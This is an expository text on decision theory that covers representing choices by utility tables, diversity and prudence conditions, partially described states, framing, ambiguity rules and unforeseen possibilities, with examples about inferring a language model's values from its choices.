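An act weakly dominates another if it is at least as good at every belief and better at some. In the previous section's joint project, working is weakly dominated for a woman who prefers slacking whatever she expects of her colleague. Her choices fit a table in which slacking is better by 10 whether or not he works. They fit equally well a table in which slacking is better by 1 if he works and by 1,000 if he doesn't. No belief makes her indifferent between the two acts, so her choices don't determine the ratio between these differences.

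A further act recovers some of the information. Let a be better than b at every belief, and let a overtake a third act, c, at 0.3 while b overtakes c at 0.6. Write the advantage of a over c as p − 0.3 and the advantage of b over c as k(p − 0.6). The advantage of a over b is then

(p − 0.3) − k(p − 0.6),

and it has to be positive from p = 0 to p = 1. Any k between 0.5 and 1.75 will do. If k is 1, a is better than b by 0.3 in both states. If k is 1.5, a is better by 0.1 in state 1 and by 0.6 in state 2. Had a and b traded places at some belief, that belief would have fixed k exactly.

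So when one act dominates another, we get a range instead of an equation, which leaves less information for conditions that compare exact rates of change. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem avoids the problem too, because diversity requires that, for any two acts, each is better than the other at some belief. This limits experiments. A dominated option is an obvious way to check that a model has understood the question, and it can still be used for that, but the exact theorems don't apply to a set of acts that includes it.

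### Can choices reveal strength of preference?

Perea argues in *Consequentialism in dynamic games* that when no act is weakly dominated, the utility differences within a state are unique up to a common positive factor. He therefore interprets the difference between u(a,s) and u(b,s) as how strongly the agent prefers a to b when she is sure of state s. In state 1, Ann's utilities for b and c differ by 1.0, those for a and b by 0.8, and those for c and d by only 0.2.

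The uniqueness claim needs an exception. Suppose the only acts are a bet on horse 1, a bet on horse 2 and the split ticket. All three comparisons switch at the same place, where the two horses are equally likely to win, and no act dominates another. If the prize is worth 1, the ticket has utility 0.5 whichever horse wins. Changing these utilities to 0.9 if horse 1 wins and 0.1 if horse 2 wins leaves every ranking the same, but it makes the ticket almost as good as the bet on horse 1 when that horse is sure to win. The rankings reveal strength of preference only if the comparisons switch at places different enough to measure one against another.

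Even then, the reading assumes that strength of preference varies linearly with belief. When Ann is sure of state 1, her choices show only that she ranks the acts in the order a, b, c, d. Inferring the sizes of the steps between them requires both this assumption and the other beliefs at which she switches. The assumption can't be tested with only two acts, because any switching point fits it. With four acts and two states, it has one testable consequence, that five of the switching points determine the sixth.

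Some departures from linearity would never show up in choices. Suppose everything matters more to Ann as state 1 becomes more likely, so that each strength of preference at belief p is (1 + p) times what the table gives. The strengths still add up across acts and every choice stays the same, but the strengths no longer vary linearly with p. Choices can therefore support claims about the relative strength of two preferences at one belief, but they can't show that a preference is stronger at 80 percent than at 20. Using evidence from outside the rankings, such as how reliably an agent repeats a choice, requires further assumptions.

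### O'Callaghan's weaker condition

O'Callaghan's *Second-Order Inductive Inference* weakens diversity instead of replacing it, using a condition called conditional-2-diversity. Stated for beliefs instead of past cases, the condition is that for any three acts x, y and z, at least one of two sets of beliefs, those that favor x over y and those that favor y over x, must include both a belief that favors x over z and one that favors z over x. If the other conditions hold, this amounts to requiring that at least three of the six strict orderings of any three acts occur. Two states are enough for that, and Ann meets the requirement easily, since any three of her acts occur in four orderings.

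But Beth also satisfies the weaker condition, so it can't tell them apart. O'Callaghan therefore adds a second condition, which he calls prudence. A prudent predictor checks in advance that she could extend her rankings to a new kind of case. For beliefs, the test adds an imaginary state and supposes that the agent would reverse one of her present strict rankings if she were sure of that state. She then has to rank the acts for beliefs that give the new state an intermediate probability. Prudence requires that, for any three or four acts, she can do so while respecting order, combination and continuity and keeping her old rankings unchanged. She must also be able to end up with at least as many strict orderings as she could have had by ignoring transitivity.

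Geometry explains why Ann passes and Beth fails. The imaginary state turns the segment of beliefs into one edge of a triangle, and each switching point becomes the end of a line that runs into the triangle. Suppose Ann would rank the acts b, c, a, d if she were sure of the imaginary state. She can then draw the six lines so that the three lines for each group of three acts meet at a point inside the triangle. This gives four points and the six lines that join them. By a classical theorem of projective geometry, the places where five such lines cross an edge determine where the sixth crosses it, which for these acts is 0.5. Beth's sixth line starts at 0.45, so no such drawing exists for her. To stay transitive, she has to keep the lines for at least one group from meeting, and then some orderings never occur.

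O'Callaghan proves that the basic conditions, the weaker form of diversity and prudence all hold if and only if there is a table in which no row dominates another and no row is a weighted combination of two others, where the weights sum to one and may be negative. The table is unique to the same extent as Gilboa and Schmeidler's. The restriction on weighted combinations still excludes the split ticket, so Perea's theorem covers cases that O'Callaghan's doesn't.

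In return, the weaker diversity condition prevents failures that occur when too many acts have coinciding boundaries. O'Callaghan's example has infinitely many acts, one for each point of a square. If state 1 is less likely than state 2, the agent ranks the points by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties. If state 1 is more likely, she reverses the ranking, and if the states are equally likely, she is indifferent. Her preference between any two acts therefore switches only where the probability of state 1 is one half. But no assignment of real numbers to the points reproduces a ranking with such tie-breaks, so no table can represent her preferences.

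O'Callaghan also compares the computing needed to check the two diversity conditions on a given table. With m acts and n states, the original condition involves every group of four acts and takes on the order of

[m(m − 1)(m − 2)(m − 3)/24] × n³

steps. The weaker one involves groups of three and takes on the order of

[m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6] × n.

For four acts and four states the figures are 64 and 16. For ten acts and five states they are 26,250 and 600.

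These figures leave out prudence, which O'Callaghan concedes is more demanding for the agent than the basic conditions. A researcher with a finite list of states can test for it without asking about imaginary ones. O'Callaghan shows that prudence then holds exactly when one can choose the scales so that D(a,c) = D(a,b) + D(b,c) for every three acts, the sum that failed for Beth. He adds that an agent who isn't prudent has, in general, no chance of passing this test by luck. In the four-act example, transitivity allows a to overtake d anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, but only one point in that range fits a table. A model that switched at that point would give evidence for a table, whereas under full diversity the sum would follow from the other conditions.

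### Rankings that vary nonlinearly

Beth's preferences can be represented numerically, though not by a table. O'Callaghan (2013), in *Ordinal, nonlinear context-dependence*, studies rankings that vary with a context, which can be anything from a reference point to a memory of past cases or a belief about other players. He assumes that the set of acts is finite or countable, that the ranking in every context is complete and transitive, and that strict preferences still hold after small changes of context. Then some function U(a,x) ranks the acts correctly in each context x and varies continuously with x. The theorem does not require the combination condition, and beliefs over a finite list of states meet its technical requirements.

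For Beth, we can keep Ann's averages for b, c and d and bend the line for a:

- 4p − 2 up to p = 0.4
- 8p − 3.6 from 0.4 to 0.45
- 4p − 1.8 above 0.45

This function gives all of Beth's rankings, including the early switch between a and d. A similar function could represent the model from the previous section that ignores any chance below 40 percent.

Whether Beth has made a mistake is debatable. O'Callaghan gives a case with three states and four acts in which every group of three acts shows all six orderings, yet one boundary is still out of place. He sees "no behavioural reason" why the boundary should lie where a utility table requires it to be. Perea would answer that strength of preference is linear, but that describes a kind of agent without giving Beth a reason to become one. At each belief she ranks her options consistently, so nobody can exploit her there by leading her around a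 cycle.

O'Callaghan's later work gives a better reason for the additive rule in one special case, a dealer who quotes prices for bonds. There the rule requires the return from the first year to the third to match the return from the first to the second followed by the return from the second to the third. If it doesn't, another trader can buy one way, sell the other and make a riskless profit. Beth isn't quoting prices for her strengths of preference, so the argument doesn't apply to her.

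She loses predictability. The numbers in a nonlinear function have no common scale. At 80 percent, the function above puts a ahead of d by 1.4, but another equally good function could put it ahead by 14. O'Callaghan acknowledges this loss and that a linear representation takes far fewer questions to identify. For ten acts and two states without dominance or coinciding boundaries, 17 well-chosen switching points are enough to build a table, one for the first pair of acts and two for each of the other eight acts. The table then predicts the remaining 28 points. Without a table, a researcher has to measure all 45, because the known points only narrow down where the others can be.

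## States that are only partly described

The results so far assume that the researcher and the agent work with the same list of states. A short prompt can easily leave out a distinction that matters to the choice. Suppose a model has to decide whether to treat a patient or wait, and treating is better than waiting by these amounts:

| | Severe disease | Mild disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|---|
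| Advantage of treating | 10 | −1 | −4 |

The prompt gives the chance p that the patient has the disease, but not how severe the disease is likely to be. If the model assumes that half of all cases are severe, treating a sick patient has an average advantage over waiting of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. The model then treats when 4.5p − 4(1 − p) is positive, which is when p is above about 47 percent. If it assumes that only a tenth of cases are severe, the average advantage is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, and the model treats only when p is above about 98 percent.

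The values in the three-column table never changed, but a researcher who looks only at p would need one table with 4.5 in the "disease" column and another with 0.1, and might conclude that the model now placed almost no value on treating sick patients. The researcher can't tell from the switching point whether the model's values changed or only its assumed share of severe cases. A model that assumes half of all cases are severe, but values treating a severe case at only 1.2, also has an average advantage of 0.1 and switches at 98 percent. To distinguish the two explanations, the researcher has to state the share of severe cases in the prompt.

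Hidden severity can't explain every choice, though. If r is the share of cases that are severe, the average advantage of treating a sick patient is 11r − 1, and the switching point is 4/(3 + 11r), which falls only to about 29 percent when every case is severe. So if a model treats at 20 percent, either its values differ from those in the table or it does not believe the stated probability.

### When merging states is harmless

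Let E be a group of states that the prompt merges into one, such as severe and mild disease. The entry for act a in the merged column is

Σ p(s | E) u(a,s),

where the sum runs over the states in E, and p(s | E) is the probability of s given that one of the states in E is the true one. This average stays the same as long as the relative probabilities within the group do, however likely the group as a whole becomes. If half of all cases are severe at every value of p, a table with the columns "disease" and "no disease" predicts every choice. If the relative probabilities shift, the entry generally shifts too.

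The one general exception occurs when the differences in utility between acts are the same in every merged state. Merging is then also harmless, because choices depend only on those differences. If treating had been better by 4.5 in both severe and mild cases, the prompt could have left out severity.

The relative probabilities may also change with the very number that the researcher varies. Suppose the model takes a high disease rate as a sign that doctors are finding many mild cases, and so assumes that the share of severe cases is 1 − p. The advantage of treating is then

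p(10 − 11p) − 4(1 − p) = −11p² + 14p − 4,

which is positive only between about 43 and 84 percent. The model waits at 20 percent, treats at 60 and waits again at 90. No table with two columns fits these choices, because they violate the combination condition. With three states there is no violation. The chance of severe disease is 16 percent at the first belief, 24 percent at the second and 9 percent at the third, so the middle belief is not a mixture of the other two. A reversal is therefore evidence against a single table only if the researcher has ruled out a hidden distinction of this kind.

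### Options described in words

Savage did not think it was always possible to avoid the problem by listing every distinction that might matter. *Making decisions in large worlds* recounts that he held his theory to be valid only in a "small world", where people can always consider the possible consequences of a choice before making it. In a large world, some possibilities cannot be considered until they arise.

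Another approach starts from the options as the agent would describe them and constructs the states afterwards. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) treat an option as a short program, such as "if the forecast is rain, take the umbrella; otherwise leave it at home". They call the condition a test, which is a statement that is either true or false. The agent also has a "theory", the statements she takes for granted. A complete description specifies whether each test is true or false. If the agent can rank all her options, the complete descriptions consistent with her theory can serve as the states.

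The main axiom, cancellation, compares two equally long lists of programs. Suppose that under every complete description the two lists lead to the same actions, each the same number of times. If the agent finds the program on the first list at least as good as its counterpart on the second in every pair but the last, then in the last pair she must find the program on the second list at least as good. For example, let the first list contain "take the umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it" and "leave it if the forecast is rain, otherwise take it", and let the second contain "always take it" and "always leave it". Whatever the forecast, each list leads to taking the umbrella once and leaving it once. If the agent likes the first program at least as much as always taking the umbrella, she must like always leaving it at least as much as taking it only on a dry forecast, because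 the programs in each pair differ only in what she does when the forecast is dry.

Blume and colleagues prove that the preferences of an agent who can rank all the programs can be represented by one probability distribution and one utility function if and only if they satisfy cancellation. This result covers some people whose choices seem to depend on wording. The paper gives the example of a study by McNeil and others in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read how many patients out of 100 survive each treatment, and another read the equivalent numbers of deaths. Radiation was preferred by 18 percent of the first group and 44 percent of the second. Someone who doesn't connect "90 live" with "10 die" can treat these as separate tests, so one utility function can fit different choices under the two wordings. If the person's theory includes the equivalence,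 they have to choose the same treatment both times.

An experiment on framing tests both whether the agent maximizes expected utility and whether she understands the problem as the experimenter does. The same seems to be true when someone rewords a prompt and gets a different answer from a language model. The different answer doesn't settle what went wrong. Failing to recognize that two descriptions are equivalent is still a failure, even if it isn't a change of goals.

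Coarse wording can also change how likely an event seems. Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people would pay more for insurance covering hospitalization for any disease than for insurance covering hospitalization for any reason, although the second policy also covers accidents. Tversky and Koehler explained such results by attaching probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. On this account, a person can think "storm damage, fire damage or other damage" more likely than "damage", and so value insurance against it more, even though she minds the damage just as much under either description.

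The drawback of this flexibility is that, in the basic version of the theory, the representation constructs the outcomes along with the states. Blume and colleagues first derive what amounts to a utility table, then turn it into an outcome utility by choosing suitable outcomes. They accept that the result is sensible only if something outside their theory justifies that choice.

The probabilities and utilities are also far from unique. Suppose there is one test and two actions, a and b, and the agent ranks a first, then "a if the test is true, otherwise b", then "b if the test is true, otherwise a", and b last. Any probability above one half for the test fits this ranking, combined with any utility that makes a better than b.

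### When the agent can't rank two options

Blume and colleagues allow an agent to leave some options unranked against each other. They represent her preferences by a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function. She finds one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every pair in the set. Whether a single utility function is enough depends on how freely one can choose the states and outcomes.

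In the simplest example from Blume and colleagues, the agent cannot compare a with b, and there are no tests, so there is only one complete description and therefore only one state. A single utility function on that state can't represent the agent, because it would make one option at least as good as the other. We can instead use two utility functions that rank a and b in opposite orders, or keep one utility function, add a second state, and allow the agent different possible beliefs about which state is the true one. Blume and colleagues prove that a single utility function with added states always works for agents who satisfy a stronger version of cancellation, as long as we may also choose the outcomes. The added states represent the different ways the agent might fill the gaps in its ranking.

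The woman with the umbrella shows what this involves. In the first section, being soaked was worth 0 on an ordinary day and −20 on the day of an interview, which gave switching points of one third and one eighth. Suppose she can't decide which of these numbers is right for today. She takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is above one third and leaves it when the chance is below one eighth, because both numbers agree there. In between she is undecided. No table with the columns "rain" and "dry" fits, since a table ranks any two acts at every exact probability. But we can split the rain column in two:

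| | Rain, soaking matters little | Rain, soaking matters a lot | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | −20 | 10 |

If she has no settled view about how the chance of rain divides between the first two columns, this single table also represents her as undecided over the same range. But it treats doubt about her tastes as doubt about a fact. That is accurate if, for example, she doesn't know whether the interview is today. If she has all the facts and still can't say how much she minds, the two utility functions describe her better. Blume and colleagues suggest interpreting a set of utilities as a lack of confidence in one's tastes.

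Adding states may not help if the researcher fixes the outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are winning nothing, 100 dollars or a concert ticket. A woman prefers 100 dollars to nothing, and she likes the ticket exactly as much as a bet that pays 100 dollars if it stays dry. She can't rank that bet against one that pays 100 dollars if it rains. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and 100 dollars has a utility of 1, then the utility of the bet on dry weather equals the chance of dry weather, and so must the utility of the ticket. Since she can't rank the two bets, that chance must be above one half under some of the beliefs she considers and below it under others, so no single utility for the ticket fits them all.

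In a version of the theory that includes lotteries, Blume and colleagues add conditions that rule out such cases. The most important are that the agent can rank all lotteries over the fixed outcomes and that her ranking doesn't depend on which tests are true. The woman would then like the ticket exactly as much as a lottery with known odds of winning 100 dollars. Because she likes the ticket as much as the bet on dry weather, those odds would have to be her probability of dry weather, and she could rank the two bets after all.

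A prompt that forces a choice hides such gaps, because a model that has to pick an option at 20 percent will pick one whether or not its values favor it. If the model were allowed to answer that it can't decide, the researcher might find the undecided range, although the model might also give that answer for other reasons.

### Acts that leave something open

The description of an act can be incomplete too. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) extends the approach to acts of the form "make this statement true". In its example, a policymaker can raise the minimum wage to 15 dollars. The description of the policy leaves out whether businesses will close or replace workers with machines, so the policymaker has to fill that in. Bjorndahl and Halpern model this with a rule that maps each present state to the "closest" state in which the statement is true. They borrow the idea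 from philosophical work on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different.

Suppose two policymakers both value a higher wage with no job losses at 10, a higher wage with job losses at 2, and the present situation at 6. Both think there is a 40 percent chance that the economy is strong. One assumes that jobs will survive whether or not the economy is strong, so she values raising the wage at 10 and raises it. The other assumes that jobs will survive only in a strong economy, so he values raising the wage at 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 and keeps the present wage. They have the same values and the same beliefs about the economy, and differ only in how they complete the description of the act.

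An agent's choices can reveal how she completes a partial description. Suppose that, when the economy is weak, the second policymaker is indifferent between "raise the wage, with or without job losses" and "raise the wage, with job losses", but prefers "raise the wage, without job losses" to both. He must be filling in the open description with job losses. Bjorndahl and Halpern use comparisons like these to construct the rule by which an agent completes descriptions. They prove that if an agent can rank all the acts and satisfies cancellation and three further axioms, she chooses as if she first made each act definite and then maximized expected utility. The axioms require, for example, that making something true when it is already true counts as doing nothing, and that closeness is transitive.

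The method needs a rich set of acts, including one for every complete description and one for every pair joined by "or". The states in the proof include how things were before the act as well as how they are after it. A higher wage with no job losses can therefore have one utility if the economy was strong and another if it was weak. This makes the result weaker than the first section required, because the utility function is defined on outcomes together with their history, not on outcomes alone.

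### Recovering the agent's own states

An agent may also overlook distinctions that the researcher makes. Minardi and Savochkin (2016), in *Subjective Contingencies and Limited Bayesian Updating*, show how to detect this from choices. The researcher has a complete list of states, while the agent thinks in terms of "contingencies", each of which may combine several states.

In their example, a firm will pay a single dividend and then close. The dividend is 4 dollars if demand is strong and the firm expands to meet it, 2 dollars if demand is strong but the firm doesn't expand, and 1 dollar if demand is weak. Expansion uses up money, so a mid-year report of low profit means either that the firm is expanding or that demand is weak. An investor will pay something for an option that is valuable only if the dividend is above 3 dollars. But after a low-profit report, she won't pay more than 1 dollar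 for a share.

No probability of expansion explains both choices. If it were zero, the option would be worthless to her, and if it were positive, the share would be worth more than 1 dollar after the report. But her choices fit one unchanging utility function if she distinguishes only strong demand from weak demand and takes low profit to mean weak demand. The theory also predicts that, since she thinks a dividend of 4 dollars is possible, she will still think so after some other piece of news. She might still think so after a high-profit report, although that report in fact rules out expansion.

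To find the contingencies, the researcher asks the agent to rank acts before any news and again after each possible piece of news. She still considers a state possible if changing an act's outcome in that state can affect her choice. Two states belong to the same contingency if, after every possible piece of news, she considers either both possible or neither. Minardi and Savochkin prove that the contingencies are unique if the agent satisfies their axioms. One axiom requires her to rank two acts the same way before and after a piece of news if they differ only in states that she still considers possible after it. The theory assumes that news never makes her aware of new possibilities.

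Coarse contingencies can also produce something like confirmation bias. In another example, an agent thinks hypothesis B is 60 percent likely, then sees a signal. She lumps mixed evidence together with evidence for A if B is true, and with evidence for B if A is true. She thinks B is still possible after evidence for A, but that evidence for B rules out A. After evidence for A, she values a bet that pays 1 dollar if B is true at 60 cents, although the correct probability is 37.5 percent. After evidence for B, she values it at 1 dollar, although the correct probability is about 79 percent. A researcher who assumed that she held the correct probabilities would need a strange utility function to explain what she pays.

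Minardi and Savochkin exclude agents who distinguish states that the researcher's list combines. If the list contains only "disease" and "no disease", their method can't detect that an agent distinguishes severe from mild disease. The researcher has to start with a list more detailed than the agent's and infer from her choices which distinctions she ignores.

### Beliefs given as a range

A prompt may also describe the states fully but give only a range for their probabilities. Suppose act a has utility 1 in the first state and 0 otherwise, while act b has utility 0.25 in every state. If the chance of the first state is 30 percent, a has an expected utility of 0.3 and beats b. If the prompt says only that the chance is between 20 and 40 percent, a's expected utility could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, so expected utility alone doesn't determine which act is better.

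Under the rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, the agent considers a set C of probability distributions and judges each act by its worst expected utility over that set:

minimum over p in C of Σ p(s) u(f(s)).

Here f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. The worst case for a is a 20 percent chance, which gives 0.2, so the agent chooses b. Her utilities have not changed, but a researcher who replaced the range with its midpoint would wrongly conclude that they had.

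Suppose this agent puts the chance of rain between 40 and 60 percent, and she can bet on rain, bet on dry weather or take 0.45 for sure. Each bet pays 1 if it wins and has a worst-case expected value of 0.4, so she takes the 0.45. No single probability explains this choice, because under any of them at least one bet would be worth 0.5 or more. She would also prefer to let a fair coin choose her bet, because that gives her an even chance of winning whatever the weather. Gilboa and Schmeidler call the corresponding axiom uncertainty aversion. Their paper also introduced the condition that mixing two acts with the same constant act doesn't change their ranking.

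The set C describes what the agent acts on, which may be narrower than the range in the prompt. If she treats "between 20 and 40 percent" as 27 to 33 percent, the worst case for a is 0.27, and she chooses a. One choice of a over b therefore refutes the worst-case rule only as applied to the full range.

Bewley (1986), in *Knightian decision theory*, instead gives up completeness. His agent prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Act b is better at 20 percent and act a is better at 40 percent, so she has no preference between them. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that she accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to the status quo. She therefore keeps whichever of the two acts she already holds. Two prompts that differ only in which option is the default can thus produce opposite choices from the same utilities and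 the same set of distributions.

The two rules can describe the same agent. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* gives axioms under which a single utility function and a single set of distributions produce both a unanimous ranking like Bewley's and a complete worst-case ranking. In the example, neither act is better under every distribution, but the agent chooses b if she has to.

Treating every probability in the range as equally serious may be too cautious. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, uses a graded version due to Faro. It gives each distribution p an allowance c(p), which is zero for the most plausible distributions and larger for less plausible ones. Act f is at least as good as g if, for every p,

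Σ p(s) u(f(s)) + c(p) ≥ Σ p(s) u(g(s)).

Let p be the chance of the first state, and let the allowance be the distance between p and 0.3. At 20 percent, a's expected utility of 0.2 plus the allowance of 0.1 is more than b's 0.25, and the inequality holds at every other probability too. The corresponding inequality for b over a fails at 30 percent, where the allowance is zero. The agent therefore prefers a, even though b has the higher expected utility at 20 percent. The disadvantage is that graded preferences of this kind can violate transitivity as well as completeness.

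A utility table fitted to choices at exact probabilities isn't enough to predict choices under the worst-case rule, which also depend on how good the outcomes in one state are compared with those in another. In the original umbrella table, taking the umbrella is worth 8 in the rain and 6 when it is dry, and leaving it is worth 0 and 10. If the chance of rain is between 20 and 40 percent, the worst case is 6.4 for taking it and 6 for leaving it, so the woman takes it. Adding 20 to both entries under "rain" changes none of her choices at exact probabilities, but the worst cases become 10.4 for taking it and 12 for leaving it, so she leaves it. Bewley's rule uses only differences between acts within a state, so it leaves her undecided under both tables. A researcher can therefore use the fitted table to predict when neither act will be better at every probability in a range.

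## Decisions that unfold over time and states that appear later

The acts so far have each taken a single step. An option to decide later works differently, because its value depends on a choice that the agent has yet to make. Suppose a model can take a safe act, or postpone and then choose between acts a and b without learning anything in the meantime. The payoffs depend on whether some event happens:

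| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Act a | 1 | 0 |
| Act b | 0 | 1 |
| Safe act | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Let p be the chance of the event. After postponing, the model will choose a if p is above one half and b if it is below, so postponing is worth the larger of p and 1 − p. That is 0.9 when p is 10 percent, 0.5 at 50 percent and 0.9 at 90 percent. The model should therefore postpone when p is below 30 percent or above 70 percent, and take the safe act in between.

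These choices violate the combination condition if "postpone" counts as one act. But "postpone" covers more than one option, as "answer" did in the earlier yes-or-no question, and the model's goals have not changed.

### Plans and first moves

Ranking complete plans solves this problem. A complete plan specifies what the agent will do at every later choice. "Postpone, then a" has the same row as a, and "postpone, then b" has the same row as b. A ranking of these two plans and the safe act fits every choice in the example.

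An agent has more plans to choose from when it learns something between the steps. Suppose that after postponing, the model sees a report that is right 80 percent of the time in either state. It can choose a regardless of the report, choose b regardless, follow the report or do the opposite. Following the report is worth 0.8 in both states, so postponing always beats a safe act worth 0.7. If the safe act were worth 0.85, the model would postpone only when it gave one of the states a probability above 85 percent. With three acts at the second step and four possible reports, there are 3⁴ = 81 plans.

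An experimenter who records only first moves can't tell which plan the model had in mind, but the second move helps. In the original example, a model with fixed goals should choose b after postponing at 10 percent and a after postponing at 90 percent. If it chooses a both times, fixed goals can't explain its choices, because "postpone, then a" is worth only 0.1 at 10 percent. But at 50 percent the model takes the safe act and never makes a second choice, so the experimenter has to ask it to rank the plans.

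A model's first moves alone can still show that no utility table fits its choices. A fixed act is better than postponing only at beliefs where it beats every plan that begins with postponing. With two states, each of those comparisons switches at most once as the probability of one state rises, so the beliefs that favor the fixed act form an unbroken range. No table would therefore fit a model that took the fixed act when it gave one state a probability of 10 or 90 percent but postponed at 50 percent, however many plans began with postponing.

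All this assumes that the model correctly predicts its own later choice and carries it out. If the model always picks a at the second step, out of habit, and foresees this, then postponing is worth p, so it postpones only when p is above 70 percent. Its first choices are then the same as those of a model that was never offered b.

Giving "postpone, then a" the same row as a also assumes that waiting is neither good nor bad in itself. *Foundations for Structural Preferences* (Siniscalchi 2026) makes a similar assumption, that people judge a plan only by the outcome it produces in each state, and leaves the alternative to future work. The assumption is easy to relax here. If waiting lowers utility by 0.1, we subtract 0.1 from the rows of both plans, and the switches move to 20 and 80 percent.

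### When a new state appears

A possibility that nobody had listed can also appear later. In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella is better by 8 than leaving it when it rains, and worse by 4 when it is dry. If the woman then hears for the first time about gales, which break umbrellas, the table needs a third column for them.

If her goals have stayed the same, she should rank the options as before whenever she is certain there will be no gale. O'Callaghan's test of prudence includes a corresponding requirement, which he calls "nonrevision". It keeps the umbrella's advantage at 8 in rain and −4 in dry weather, apart from the choice of unit. Her earlier choices are compatible with any value for a gale, because none of them depended on it. If she now switches between taking and leaving the umbrella when rain and a gale are equally likely and dry weather is impossible, the umbrella's disadvantage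 in a gale must be 8. If she switches when the chance of rain is 20 percent and that of a gale is 80 percent, the disadvantage is 2.

A new column can look like a change in an old one. Suppose she used to take the umbrella when the chance of rain was 40 percent and the chance of dry weather 60. Now the forecast is 40 percent rain, 30 percent dry and 30 percent gale, and she leaves it at home. Two explanations fit equally well:

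| Advantage of taking the umbrella | Rain | Dry | Gale | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old values, costly gale | 8 | −4 | −8 | −0.4 |
| She minds the rain less | 5 | −4 | −4 | −0.4 |

The researcher can distinguish the two explanations by setting the chance of a gale back to zero. Under the first explanation, she still switches when the chance of rain is one in three, but under the second, the switching point has risen to four in nine. At a 40 percent chance of rain, she therefore takes the umbrella under the first explanation and leaves it under the second.

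Once she knows about gales, she may be unable to believe that they are impossible. The researcher can then compare two plans that have the same result in a gale, such as "take the umbrella, but stay at home in a gale" and "leave the umbrella, but stay at home in a gale", so that gales don't affect which plan she prefers. With a 30 percent chance of a gale, she switches to taking the umbrella at a 23 percent chance of rain if her values haven't changed, and at 31 percent if she now minds the rain less.

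In practice, old rankings may not hold once a new state appears. O'Callaghan cites a psychological study by Bradbury and Ross in which new objects made intransitive choices more likely. He also cites Enkavi and colleagues, who found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, chose among chocolate bars less transitively than other people did, but had no difficulty ranking numbers. He compares these patients to inexperienced predictors who have to construct their preferences on the spot. A researcher who adds a state to a prompt should therefore check transitivity again before fitting a new column.

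### What happens to the old probabilities

If the prompt mentions gales without giving new probabilities, the model has to assign gales a probability and lower the others itself. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) uses choices to derive a rule for lowering them. When states are added, the probabilities of the old states shrink in proportion, so the ratios among them stay the same. If the woman thought rain 40 percent likely and dry weather 60, and now gives a gale 10 percent, her new probabilities are 36 percent for rain and 54 percent for dry weather. Ordinary Bayesian updating does the reverse, removing states that new information has ruled out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest.

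Karni and Vierø define a state as a list of what every available act would lead to. Two acts and two possible consequences give four states. Adding a third consequence gives nine states, including the original four. Adding a third act instead gives eight, because each original state splits in two according to what the new act would lead to. The probability ratios between the original states then hold between the pairs of states that replace them.

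The rule rests on two conditions that link choices before and after the discovery of a new consequence. First, two acts with the same results in all the new states keep their old ranking, as in the test with the cancelled trip. Second, the agent ranks lotteries over the old consequences as before. Both are needed because an opposite change in the utilities could otherwise offset a change in the probabilities and leave the choices the same, as with the taxi vouchers. The second condition, together with the assumption that a consequence has the same utility in every state, rules this out.

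The rule doesn't specify how much probability the new states should get. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't explain where prior probabilities come from either. This is a fair defense of the theory, but to predict a model's choice between two acts whose outcomes differ in a gale, a researcher still has to state the chance of a gale or find out what chance the model assigns to it.

The ratios can also change for good reasons. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) extends the rule to cases in which an agent becomes aware of something and learns from it at the same time. Suppose the woman discovers that her town has a storm siren, that it sounds before half of all rainy days and never before dry ones, and that it is silent this morning. The silence removes half of the 40 percent chance of rain, leaving 20 parts rain to 60 parts dry, or a 25 percent chance. She couldn't have described this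 evidence beforehand. So a shift in the old ratios shows that she has been inconsistent only if the message that revealed the new possibility carried no evidence about the old ones.

### Events given no chance

An agent may also have considered a possibility and dismissed it. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not suspecting that the mosquitoes breeding in the bowls carried yellow fever. When such a connection comes to light, Karni and Vierø again reduce the probabilities of the old states in proportion to their previous values.

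Bayes' rule cannot be used to update beliefs after an event that had zero probability, because it divides the probability of each state in the event by the event's total probability, and both are zero. The response a plan specifies for such an event also adds nothing to the plan's expected utility, so at the outset the agent is indifferent between a sensible response and a foolish one.

When rankings are available for every belief, those under beliefs that give an event a positive chance determine the utilities in its column of the table, even if the agent currently rules the event out. The belief the agent will hold if the event then happens remains unknown. If a prompt rules out a fire and a fire then breaks out, the prompt contains no probabilities for which floor it is on, so the model's choice of staircase will depend on what the model assumes about the fire's location.

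Siniscalchi's solution starts with a separate belief for each event the agent might observe, including events she initially gives zero probability. The beliefs must fit together, meaning that a single sequence of ordinary probability distributions, each giving every such event a positive probability, can approximate them all. The agent prefers plan f to plan g if, for every sequence that does this, f has the higher expected utility from some point on. Siniscalchi calls this a structural preference.

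His example is a carmaker that can research battery-powered or fuel-cell cars and is virtually certain that neither will work. If starting the research costs anything, the firm does nothing, however large the possible profit. If a subsidy covers the whole cost, it prefers to start.

This slight interest in the unlikely case is enough to reveal what the firm would believe if it happened. Suppose the subsidy covers the first line of research, batteries alone would earn 10, and both technologies together would earn 20. Exploring fuel cells after a success with batteries costs another 4. Let q be the firm's probability that fuel cells work given that batteries do. After that success, selling battery cars straight away earns 10, and exploring fuel cells first earns

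16q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 10q

on average. The firm therefore plans to explore if q is above 40 percent. If the extra cost were 6, it would do so only if q were above 60 percent, so the cost at which the plan changes reveals q. A firm that maximized ordinary expected utility and gave batteries no chance would be indifferent between the two plans at any cost.

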